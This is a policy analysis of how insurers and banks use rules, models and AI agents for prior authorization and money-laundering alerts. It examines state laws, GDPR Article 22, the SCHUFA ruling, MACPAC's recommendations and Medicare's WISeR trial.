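# Over-automation of sensitive decisions by AI agents in healthcare administration and compliance

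## Prior authorization, financial-crime alerts and what AI agents do with them

Over-automation means giving a machine more control over a decision than the stakes, the reversibility of the decision and the chance of catching errors justify. American health insurers and banks make sensitive decisions in very large numbers. Insurers decide whether to pay for treatments that doctors have ordered, and banks decide whether an unusual payment deserves an investigation and, sometimes, a report to the authorities. Nurses, physicians and compliance analysts used to make most of these judgments, with simple software to sort the files. Insurers and banks have since given parts of the work to AI models and, most recently, to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out several steps by themselves, such as reading records, using other software and recording an outcome.

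### From a doctor's order to an appeal

Prior authorization is the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before giving a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. Insurers use it to avoid spending on care that does little good. KFF, a health policy research organisation, shows the scale in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. That figure covers only Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public insurance.

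When a doctor orders physiotherapy after a knee operation, her staff first check whether the patient's plan requires approval, since the rules differ from payer to payer. They then collect the notes and test results that support the order and send them to the insurer. There, a reviewer or a program compares the file with the plan's criteria for medical necessity, which determine whether the patient's condition justifies the treatment. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) describes this as the usual sequence. The report is by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

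*Prior Authorization API*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, sets out the three answers an insurer can give under federal rules for public programmes. The insurer can approve the request and state when the approval ends, refuse it and give a specific reason, or ask for more information. Approving only part of a request, such as eight sessions instead of twelve, counts as an adverse determination, as does an outright refusal. Some refusals are administrative, made because the form is incomplete or the clinic is outside the plan's network. A program can check for a missing form about as well as a clerk can. Deciding whether a particular patient's knee needs twelve sessions takes clinical judgment, and most of the dispute over automation concerns decisions of that kind.

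Since the start of 2026, nearly all public payers have had to answer urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days, TechTarget reported. Private plans in Medicaid previously had 14 days for a standard request, according to CMS. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers the largest insurers, found that the median reply to a standard request in 2025 took about a day. Those insurers refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid plans and 18% on the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

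A patient or doctor can appeal a denial to the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about nine of every hundred denials. Among the largest insurers in 2025, the overturn rate on appeal was lower, at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% on the marketplace. A reversal does not prove that the first reviewer judged badly, because the original request may have lacked a document.

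The main risk to patients is to their health. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to state insurance legislators, cited a KFF survey of patients who had had a claim denied: 26% had significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care, and 24% saw their health decline. Patients can also lose money, and 55% of those surveyed paid more than they had expected. But an insurer that approves everything passes the cost on to its members or to taxpayers. Privacy is also at risk because every request includes part of a medical record. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that the federal health privacy law binds insurers and hospitals but may not protect data that reaches a technology company.

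### From an alert to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions, and the suspicious activity report (SAR) is one of the main ways they comply, according to FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), part of a federal bank supervisor's examination manual. A bank must file this confidential report when it suspects financial crime. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the guidance US bank examiners share, divides the reporting process into five parts: spotting unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing, and watching for activity that continues.

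A restaurant owner might deposit cash four times in a week, each time just below the amount that would trigger an automatic report. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert, and a Level 1 analyst checks for an innocent explanation, such as a busy holiday season. Usually there is one. The Paypers (2026) cites a 2023 industry estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives. If the pattern still looks wrong, a Level 2 investigator examines the account history, the other parties and the customer's documents. A designated compliance officer then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which requires someone to write a narrative explaining the suspicion. Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow* lists two further outcomes, which are to keep monitoring the account or to end the customer relationship.

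The bank generally has 30 days from detection to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), or 60 if it has not identified a suspect, and the duty usually applies to activity of $5,000 or more, according to Open Exam Prep's training guide *Escalation and Suspicious Activity Decisions*. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. This secrecy protects investigations, but it also means that a customer who loses an account because of a mistaken suspicion may never learn why. If the bank closes the alert without filing, there may be little record of the decision. The Treasury bureau that receives SARs says the law does not require a bank to document a decision not to file, as JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* explains, although under the FFIEC guidance, examiners check whether the bank has procedures for documenting such decisions.

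### Rules, predictions, drafts and agents

People use "AI" for four rather different things in this work.

| Type | How it works | In prior authorization | With a bank alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A programmer writes if-then conditions in advance | Check whether a service needs approval; approve requests that meet written criteria | Raise an alert when transactions match a set pattern |
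| Predictive model | Software finds patterns in past cases and estimates an outcome | Send a request to the right reviewer; forecast what care a patient will need | Rank alerts by how likely they are to matter |
| Generative model | Software composes new text from the material it receives | Draft the doctor's request; draft the reasons for a denial | Draft the SAR narrative |
| AI agent | A language model carries out a chain of steps with access to other software | Take a file from intake to a proposed decision | Gather evidence, summarise it and recommend closing or escalating |

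Fixed rules are the oldest form of automation in prior authorization and still the most common. The states and insurers that MACPAC interviewed mostly used rules that apply clinical criteria, often for imaging, dental care, medical equipment and drugs. An auditor can read such rules line by line, but one state official told MACPAC that AI could not be audited in the same way. Generative tools have spread among both doctors and insurers, so one model may draft a doctor's request and another may extract the facts from it for the insurer.

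Agents are newer, and the clearest documented example comes from banking. FIS, a banking software supplier, opened its AML (anti-money-laundering) Investigations Agent to all US banks in October 2026. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Paypers, it first compares an alert with the customer's type, past activity and expected behaviour. It then assembles the evidence, links each statement to a source record, and gives the analyst a recommendation with reasons. No case closes until the analyst confirms. This arrangement, in which a person must approve a system's proposed decision before it takes effect, is called a human in the loop. Most insurers have a looser version. Their software may approve a request by itself or pass it to a person, but it is not allowed to refuse one, and several states now prohibit such refusals by law.

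A single agent can perform steps that different people used to handle. If it retrieves the wrong account history at the start, its summary and recommendation will both rest on that history, and the file will still look in order to the analyst at the end.

### How many insurers and banks use it

The usual baseline for insurers' use of AI is a survey that 16 states conducted through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, between October 2024 and January 2025. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, reports that 78 of 93 insurers (84%) used AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), gives the breakdown that others tend to quote: 37% for prior authorization, 44% for claims (deciding what to pay after the patient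 has had care) and 56% for utilization management, the broader process of checking whether care is necessary.

These percentages include planned systems as well as working ones. DeFrain and colleagues list 18 companies with AI already in production for prior authorization and 16 more that expected to have it within a year. The 37% figure combines both groups as a share of 93 companies, and the figures for claims and utilization management are calculated the same way. About 19% of the companies had a working system for prior authorization, and about 33% had one for claims. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gave 29% and 62%, which match the same counts divided only by the companies that had or planned AI in that area. In answer to a separate question about individual policies, 29 companies reported having AI in production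 to review requests for approval. Depending on which answer is used, somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths of these insurers had AI running for prior authorization in early 2025.

In the survey, nine of the 76 companies that sell individual policies were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for denial, and four of the nine had it in production. Of 84 companies, 54 said that none of their AI, excluding one simple class of statistical model, ran without human intervention, and two said three-quarters of it did. The survey did not cover fixed rules, so it understates automation in the ordinary sense.

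Later evidence includes fewer figures but suggests that use is growing. Every state and insurer that MACPAC interviewed for its 2026 report had some form of automation, though the commission judged AI itself to be at an early stage. In June 2025, insurers pledged to expand real-time approvals by 2027. They put the level at that time at about 20%, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). FIS opened sales of its AI agent for banks to other customers while it was still deploying the product at Amalgamated Bank, its design partner.

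### The case for automating

Supporters of automation point first to how badly the manual process works. Some medical practices employ full-time staff solely for prior authorization. KFF reports that nearly seven in ten insured adults call it a burden, and that 24% said in a 2025 poll that their insurer had delayed care in the previous two years. Insurers approve most requests anyway, so Mello and colleagues argue that the clearly allowable ones suit automation well, because the patient gets an answer at once and the medical reviewer gains time for difficult cases.

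Measured time savings can be large. In one case study that MACPAC cites, a generative model cut the time to draft a request letter in orthopaedic surgery from 1–2 hours to 10 minutes. Vendors have reported median approval times as short as 29 seconds. In banking, the argument for agents is mostly that analysts' skills are wasted on collecting data, which takes up 40% to 60% of an investigation before analysis begins, by one estimate that FIS uses. A bank that is short of analysts can't simply generate fewer alerts, because the FFIEC guidance warns against tailoring alert volumes solely to staffing. Amalgamated Bank expects the agent to cut Level 1 review time by more than 90% and Level 2 investigation time by about 98%. These are projections, and it is unclear how much investigation would remain after a 98% cut.

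Human reviewers also make mistakes. They get tired, skip pages and treat similar files differently, while a program applies the same criteria to each request. Mello and colleagues, who are critical of much current practice, accept that many wrongful denials come from human reviewers or from older software. I think this is a real point in automation's favour that too few critics acknowledge, and it means that human review doesn't guarantee a good decision. But the matter remains unsettled because no study has yet compared rates of denial, or of wrongful denial, with and without automation, as MACPAC notes.

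### What makes automation excessive

In the definition of over-automation, stakes are how much a wrong decision harms the person it affects, and reversibility is whether a later correction undoes that harm. An insurer can refund a bill, but it cannot undo the weeks in which a patient's knee stiffened while waiting for treatment. The chance of catching errors depends on who can notice them. In prior authorization, the patient knows about a refusal, even if most patients never appeal. When a bank closes a money-laundering alert, neither the customer nor the people harmed by the laundered money know about it.

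Caution is therefore needed when software denies a treatment request at an insurer or dismisses an alert as not suspicious at a bank. Software that can only approve treatments may do patients little harm even if it is fairly crude, because every doubtful file goes to a person. But even very accurate software may be a poor choice for closing alerts unsupervised if nobody will ever discover its mistakes.

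An inaccurate model is a different problem from over-automation. An advocate for Medicaid patients told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's prior authorization algorithm had led to denials for large numbers of people. Correcting the code fixes that error. Whether the process was over-automated is a separate question, which depends on why an outsider had to find the error and whether anyone at the agency was reading the denials.

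A rule can also be unjust no matter who applies it. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often had lower spending because they had less access to care. A human reviewer who applied the same formula faithfully would have reached the same result, so someone has to change the formula itself.

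Over-automation can occur even when the model is accurate and the rule is fair. An agent might apply sound criteria for physiotherapy and decide 97 of 100 cases correctly, while no clinician at the insurer sees the three errors until a patient complains. Better code would help a little, and the criteria need no change. The insurer has to move the decision boundary, the line between the cases a system may settle alone and the cases a person must decide.

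## When a machine has made the decision

An insurer that wants to change which decisions it leaves to software has to know which ones software makes now, and this is hard to establish. Software may have selected a case for review, written the summary that the physician read, and recommended the denial that the physician signed. Whether the physician or the software made that decision depends on what the physician contributed.

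### Deciding, recommending, selecting, summarising

Software can have four roles in such a case. It can decide a request itself, so that its output takes effect without further action by a person, as when a program approves a scan within seconds. It can recommend an outcome that a person then accepts or rejects. It can select which requests pass at once and which a person will examine. It can summarise a long medical record in the page or two that the reviewer reads.

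Suppose a doctor requests twelve sessions of physiotherapy for a patient after a knee operation. If software approves only eight and the letter goes out, the software has made an adverse determination. If it proposes eight to a reviewer, she can still grant twelve, but she has to disagree with the proposal to do so. If it only flags the request because twelve is more than most patients get, a clinician starts without a proposed answer, and the patient loses a few days. If the software writes a summary that omits the infection that set back the patient's recovery, a conscientious reviewer can weigh everything she is shown and still decide wrongly. She would have to open the full record to find the omission, even though the insurer bought the summary to save her from doing that.

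*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Execution matters for AI agents because an agent that can write into the insurer's system goes from recommending to deciding as soon as somebody removes the confirmation step, even if the model stays the same.

Selection and summary are common, but they are easy to overlook because they happen before anyone has proposed an outcome. Some states told MACPAC that they use generative tools to turn incoming requests into structured data and to summarise clinical reviewers' notes when answering appeals. MACPAC also lists drafting the reasons for a denial as a possible use. This is closer to recommending than to summarising, because a reviewer who receives a finished denial letter only has to send it.

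### "AI does not deny care"

UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Cigna and Aetna have also said that they never use AI to deny claims or care. These statements are probably accurate if "deny" means making the decision. The states and insurers that told MACPAC they let software make decisions all said it can only approve a request or refer it to a clinician. But these are their own accounts, and nobody MACPAC interviewed could identify a state monitoring program designed for automation in prior authorization.

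DeVeydt's statement about approvals is harder to accept. Some insurers do let software approve requests with no person involved, and the often-cited median approval time of 29 seconds comes from UnitedHealth Group's own announcement about prescription drugs. Perhaps he doesn't count that program as AI, which could make his statement true.

The best-known reply to the insurers' claim comes from Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so works for the side whose requests insurers refuse. She told TechTarget that the claim is technically true, but that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway," because software approves the simple requests and clinicians see only the rest.

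A hypothetical example makes her point easier to judge. Suppose an insurer receives 100 requests, and reviewers who saw all of them would refuse 12, about the Medicare Advantage rate. Software now approves 60 of the clear ones. Reviewers see the other 40 and, if they judge as before, still refuse 12. No patient is worse off, and 60 get a faster answer. But reviewers now refuse 30% of the requests they see instead of 12%, and they know that the software did not approve any of those requests. If that knowledge leads them to refuse four more, the sorting will have caused four denials, even though the software itself denied no requests.

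So selection is harmless unless it changes how reviewers judge each file. Insurers hold the data that would show whether it does. Sutter wants them to publish approval, denial and overturn rates by type of service, with separate figures for requests that software sent to a clinician and those it did not. Most insurers publish nothing so detailed. Sorting is also older than AI. Nurses at insurers have commonly approved simple requests and passed the doubtful ones to a physician, who therefore did not see a representative sample either. But insurers now often treat the sorting criteria as proprietary and may change them, so a clinic cannot tell whether an extra hour of documentation will get a request through.

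Sutter does not oppose automation as such. Her company and a national insurer run an exchange for radiology requests in which no employee on either side handles the file. She puts its success rate at 92%.

Critics of the insurers also sometimes fail to distinguish AI that supports a decision from AI that makes it. *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, from the National Health Law Program, which advocates for people on Medicaid, reports that 8–12% of health plans use AI to support denials, then calls these automated denials. But the AI may only be summarising the file for the person who issues the denial. The 12% figure also matches the insurance regulators' count for individual policies, which included companies that were only planning or exploring such tools.

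### "Sole basis" and "solely automated"

Lawmakers have mainly regulated AI's role in making decisions, and they have relied on the word "sole" or "solely" to define that role. In Maryland and Nebraska, an AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. That rule alone is easy to satisfy, because the insurer can claim a second basis once a physician has glanced at the recommendation and agreed. Both states also have stricter rules. Nebraska requires a physician or clinical peer to make every adverse determination, and Maryland forbids AI tools from replacing a clinician's judgment.

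Arizona's law is more specific about how the reviewer must behave. According to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a medical director must use "independent medical judgment" and may consider someone else's recommendation but not "rely solely" on it. This at least gives a court something to look for, though the standard again includes the word "solely". The law firm also notes that several class actions now depend on how much human involvement is enough.

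The word "delaying" in the Maryland and Nebraska laws could cover more than their sponsors may have intended. If a program approves one request in seconds and puts another in a six-day queue, it has delayed the second patient's care, and no person chose which patient would wait. An insurer would answer that the human review these laws require takes time. Both readings seem possible, but under the literal one, the laws would cover a program's selection of which requests must wait.

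European law starts from a broader rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. European health insurers have less room to automate than lenders because, even under these exceptions, a decision may not rest on health data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

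On its face, Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as refusals, whereas the American laws mostly cover denials. But it is laxer about when a human must be involved. Where the contract or consent exception applies, software may refuse a person without human review, and the company must then let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The stricter American laws require a clinician to review the case before it is denied. This difference matters a great deal in practice, because people seldom use rights they have to exercise themselves, as the low rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage suggests.

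### The SCHUFA ruling

The wording of Article 22 seemed to let a company avoid its restrictions by having software produce a score, passing it to another company and saying that the recipient makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, took this position in the dispute that led to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*.

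A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and she went to court.

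According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody seriously disputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The open question was whether a score is itself a decision. The court held that it is when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* traces this to the finding that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant had a poor score.

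The court also had a practical reason. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score to the woman, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have the information. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that companies could circumvent Article 22 if a score counted only as a preparatory act.

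The American insurers' statement resembles SCHUFA's defence. The GDPR does not govern how a US insurer treats an American patient, but the court's reasoning offers a better test of who made the decision than the signature on the letter. The test is how often the human outcome follows the machine's output. If reviewers confirm nearly every denial that software recommends, then on this reasoning the software has made the decision. However, SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the worry about missing explanations is weaker when one insurer employs the reviewers and also runs the software. A high rate of agreement can also come from either good recommendations or inattentive reviewers. To tell which, someone has to look at cases in which the recommendation was wrong and count how often the reviewer noticed.

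Selection and summary mostly fall outside this test too. In the example with 100 requests, reviewers refuse 30% of the cases that software sends them, far from "almost all". A summary gives no score or verdict to follow, so a reviewer can depend on it completely without "drawing strongly" on any identifiable output. A regulator who wants to govern these roles has to write rules specifically for them, such as requiring reviewers to open the original record before refusing a request.

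The EU has not amended Article 22 but may still do so. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change in the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to EU digital law. The change would let companies automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could make it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states apparently had doubts too, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, seemed to drop the restructuring of the article.

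The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. A summary of that position in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers personal data, research, cookies and incident reports but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations on a final text can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which is due in February 2027 according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm NautaDutilh, states that the existing rules apply in full until the institutions agree.

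### Why software may approve but not deny

American practice has converged on one rule. Software may approve a request by itself, but only a qualified person may refuse it or grant less than the doctor asked for. The insurer keeps most of the speed of automation and uses clinicians only for decisions that could hurt someone. The argument for the rule has three premises, some sounder than others.

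It assumes, first, that a wrongful denial is worse than a wrongful approval. This is hard to dispute for most requests, because a denial falls on one sick person, while the cost of an approval spreads across everyone who pays premiums or taxes. The total is still considerable. MACPAC cites estimates of wasteful spending in American healthcare that run from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year, though over-generous approvals account for only some of that. An approval can also injure the patient. An unnecessary back operation carries the same surgical risks as a necessary one, and a patient who trusts her surgeon has no reason to appeal the approval. The premise is therefore strong for physiotherapy or a wheelchair but weaker for invasive procedures. For a bank's money-laundering alerts the reverse is true, because the outcome that pleases the customer is the one that most needs human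 review.

Supporters of the rule are also mostly wrong to assume that an insurer can correct an individual wrongful approval. Once the surgeon has operated, the insurer can at best dispute the bill with a clinic that relied on its approval. It can correct its own approval rule so that later patients get better decisions, but this requires someone to examine a sample of the automatic approvals. Sutter describes reviewers moving away from that work, from checking random samples for accuracy to investigating the cases that software refers to them.

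The insurer has a financial motive to check approvals, and its claims data would show a sudden jump in one clinic's approvals. It also has something to look for, because clinics already try to find out which details get a request approved automatically, and software that drafts requests can learn to include those details whether or not they describe the patient well. The premise is acceptable if the insurer samples its approvals, but doubtful otherwise.

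The last premise is that the person catches the software's errors. MACPAC relies on it when it argues that expert reviewers can recognise and reverse an incorrect denial. The commission concedes that the risk remains if reviewers are not thorough, or if the software presents a case in a way that nudges them towards agreement. It also reports a US Senate subcommittee's finding that, at one or more Medicare Advantage insurers, the denial rate for post-acute care (nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as automation was introduced. The rate doubled even though Medicare Advantage rules require a person with medical expertise to make such denials. The timing doesn't show that automation caused the increase, and some of the extra denials may have been right. But how well reviewers detect a machine's mistakes depends heavily on their time, information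 and incentives, which the approve-only rule doesn't address.

Even where all the premises hold, the rule covers less than it seems to. An insurer can comply with it while setting the software to approve very little, so that many ordinary requests go to reviewers who have a few minutes for each. The rule also usually applies only to decisions about medical necessity. One state told MACPAC that its system automatically issues denials for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete request, with instructions for the doctor to resubmit. That is sensible when a date of birth is missing, but less clearly harmless when the missing item is a note showing that cheaper treatment failed, because deciding whether the file is complete is then close to deciding whether the patient qualifies.

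### What the states require

By December 2025, seven states had used their authority over commercial health plans to pass laws on automation in prior authorization. According to MACPAC, six of them require a human to review every denial, but the details of the laws vary considerably.

| State | Rule on denials | Tools covered | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | A licensed provider must individually review each one | AI only | None listed |
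| California | A licensed clinician decides; the tool must use the patient's own clinical information | AI and fixed rules | Audit on request |
| Illinois | A clinical peer reviews appeals of automated denials; automated denials must follow accredited criteria | AI and fixed rules | None listed |
| Indiana | No human review rule in the 2025 law | No definition listed | Insurers publish requirements and denial statistics |
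| Maryland | AI may not be the sole basis; the tool must use the patient's own clinical information | AI only | Audit on request; insurers check accuracy quarterly |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis; a physician or clinical peer decides | AI only | Audit on request; insurers disclose AI use publicly |
| Texas | Only a human may issue one | AI and fixed rules | Audit on request |

Illinois may not belong among the six. As MACPAC summarises the law, a clinician must review appeals, and any automated process for denials must use evidence-based criteria from an accredited source, so the legislature presumably expects some denials to be automated. California may be stricter than the usual rule. In MACPAC's summary, a licensed clinician must make all final approvals as well as denials, which, read literally, would rule out automatic approval.

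Which tools a law covers, shown in the column on tools, may matter more than its wording about denials. The definitions in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska leave out fixed rules, the most common kind of automation. This gap does little harm in Nebraska, where a human must make every adverse determination anyway. In Maryland, a program that applies a crude fixed rule could fall outside safeguards that apply to a much better model. Advocates for patients and doctors asked MACPAC for a broad definition for this reason. People in several other groups warned that a definition covering both fixed rules and machine learning could subject simple tools to requirements meant for machine learning, or else be too lenient on the riskier models.

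Crowell & Moring's May 2026 review also lists Nevada among the states that require human review and bar insurers from relying solely on AI, which brings the number of states with some kind of law to at least eight. Indiana acted again in March 2026, barring insurers from using automated systems to downcode a claim (pay for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed) on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has reviewed the patient's medical record. This is one of the few provisions that specify which document the reviewer must look at. Connecticut, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Washington had bills pending when the two reviews were written, as did Illinois and Maryland, which already have laws.

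### MACPAC's four recommendations

States run Medicaid in two ways: they pay private managed care plans to cover people, or they pay doctors and hospitals directly, which is called fee-for-service. For managed care, a federal regulation requires an individual with appropriate expertise to make any decision to refuse a service or authorise less than was requested. The word "individual" suggests a human, but the regulation does not mention software. Fee-for-service has no equivalent requirement.

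MACPAC's commissioners voted 17–0 for each of four recommendations in May 2026 and published them in June. Under the first, the federal agency CMS would issue guidance on the managed care regulation. The guidance would state that automated tools alone may not make an adverse determination, that each determination must reflect the individual patient's needs, and that all existing duties, such as giving reasons, apply whether or not the plan used software. The second would change the fee-for-service regulation so that it also requires a qualified human.

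The other two recommendations concern information. States often learn that a plan has automated something only if the plan tells them or its denial rate visibly changes. The commission therefore wants CMS to show states how to use the oversight powers they already have. For instance, a state could ask a new contractor to demonstrate its software during the pre-contract inspection, or add questions about automation to the annual report each plan must supply. The fourth recommendation is that states amend their contracts to require plans to disclose where they use automation and how they test and supervise it. The Congressional Budget Office expects none of the four recommendations to affect direct federal spending on Medicaid.

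The two recommendations on human review would probably change little at most plans, as MACPAC more or less acknowledges, because the plans it interviewed already send denials to a clinician. The recommendations are useful as a backstop, especially in fee-for-service, where it is unclear whether every state has such a policy. They would also restrict software only in deciding denials. MACPAC suggests the guidance could confirm that plans may use software to review, route and approve requests and to assist human reviewers.

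Disclosure could do more, depending on what states ask for. A state would learn nothing new from being told that a clinician signs each denial. If plans reported denial and overturn rates by how software had routed the request, roughly as Sutter is asking, the state could see whether the routing changes outcomes. Few people can currently find out, because the outside organisations that review Medicaid plans don't have to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate. A state can require this reporting in its next contract without waiting for the federal government.

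### The federal attempt to override state laws

While the states were legislating, the Trump administration moved to stop them from regulating AI. A 2025 executive order directs the Commerce Secretary and the Attorney General to identify state AI laws that the administration considers onerous and to act against them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state AI rules.

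The administration argues that state rules hold back innovation, and people in the industry have more specific complaints. A representative of a Medicaid plan told MACPAC that approval procedures for new technology differ from state to state and take substantial time and money to get through. A doctors' representative had similar worries. Another plan said that regulation could keep it from adopting tools it may need to meet the new, shorter deadlines for decisions, so patients might wait longer for answers.

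The National Health Law Program replies that an executive order cannot preempt state law, and that in 2025 Congress rejected proposals to limit the states' powers over AI. Even so, it fears that a state expecting a lawsuit from the Justice Department may repeal its protections or settle for ones that insurers can easily evade. The group adds that this is not a dispute between Republican and Democratic states, and the laws in Texas and Nebraska, as well as California and Maryland, support that claim. If the state laws were repealed, no federal rules would replace them, since MACPAC found that as of June 2026 neither Congress nor the executive branch had legislated or regulated on automation in prior authorization.

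The complaint that state laws form a patchwork supports a common federal standard, but it is a poor argument for removing those laws before such a standard exists. Several of the state officials MACPAC interviewed wanted federal rules, and one proposed a federal minimum that states could build on. Others were wary, including one whose state has its own AI oversight and might have to redo it. The compliance burden comes mostly from differing definitions, audits and approval procedures, which a federal minimum could harmonise while still requiring a human reviewer. That requirement adds little to the burden, and insurers say they meet it everywhere.

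If preemption came, the approve-only rule might survive better than the other provisions. A legislature can write a law that requires a licensed clinician to review every denial and never mentions AI, and such a law looks like ordinary insurance regulation. The provisions on bias, audits and disclosure of AI use are more vulnerable, and the executive order already singles out state rules against discrimination by AI systems. They are also the provisions that give a state some view of how software selects and summarises cases before a clinician sees them.

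## When the reviewer earns more by refusing: Medicare's WISeR trial

The rule that only a qualified person may refuse a treatment request does not specify how that person's employer is paid. Since January 2026, Medicare has been testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in which private companies review requests with the help of AI. A clinician must confirm every refusal, and the company earns a fee only if the refusal stands. The trial applies to Original Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and had rarely asked them to seek approval in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025), it is one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the history of Original Medicare.

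### Two routes to payment

WISeR runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One company handles each state, and CMS says this is the first model from its innovation centre in which all the participants are technology companies. The trial began with 13 kinds of treatment. The list in DLA Piper (2026) includes epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, a knee procedure for arthritis, surgery on fractured vertebrae, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal.

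CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives doctors in these states two options. A doctor can ask for approval before the treatment, and the company should answer within three days, or within two if waiting would endanger the patient. An approval is valid for 120 days. The doctor can also treat the patient first and bill Medicare. The regional contractor that pays Medicare's bills holds the claim while the company reviews it. The doctor has 45 days to supply the records, and the company should decide within three days of receiving them.

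The second route makes prior authorization formally voluntary, but a clinic that takes it may not be paid for its work. A Phoenix pain specialist told KFF Health News that by May Medicare still had not paid him for nine epidurals (CBS News, *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*).

A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. A formal Medicare appeal is possible only after she has performed the treatment, billed for it and had the claim denied. If she understandably won't perform an expensive operation without approval, her patient can't appeal.

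### What the companies earn

To work out the fee for a refusal, CMS first estimates what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the treatment. It then subtracts the share of such claims that its contractors were already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, because the company did not produce those savings. The company receives 25% of the remainder, adjusted for quality:

fee = typical spending × (1 − 2025 denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

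If a treatment usually costs Medicare $1,000 and the contractors denied 10% of claims for it in 2025, a company with a good quality score earns $225 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. The formula for claims reviewed after treatment is similar but starts from the actual bill.

Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* put the company's share at up to 20%. The 25% rate comes from the CMS guide. CMS revised that guide in December 2025 to match an amendment to the companies' participation agreements, so the lower figure may reflect earlier terms.

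CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the formula deters bad refusals. The company gets one fee per patient and treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits, and pays for every extra review itself. If the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal, the company loses the fee. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the trial.

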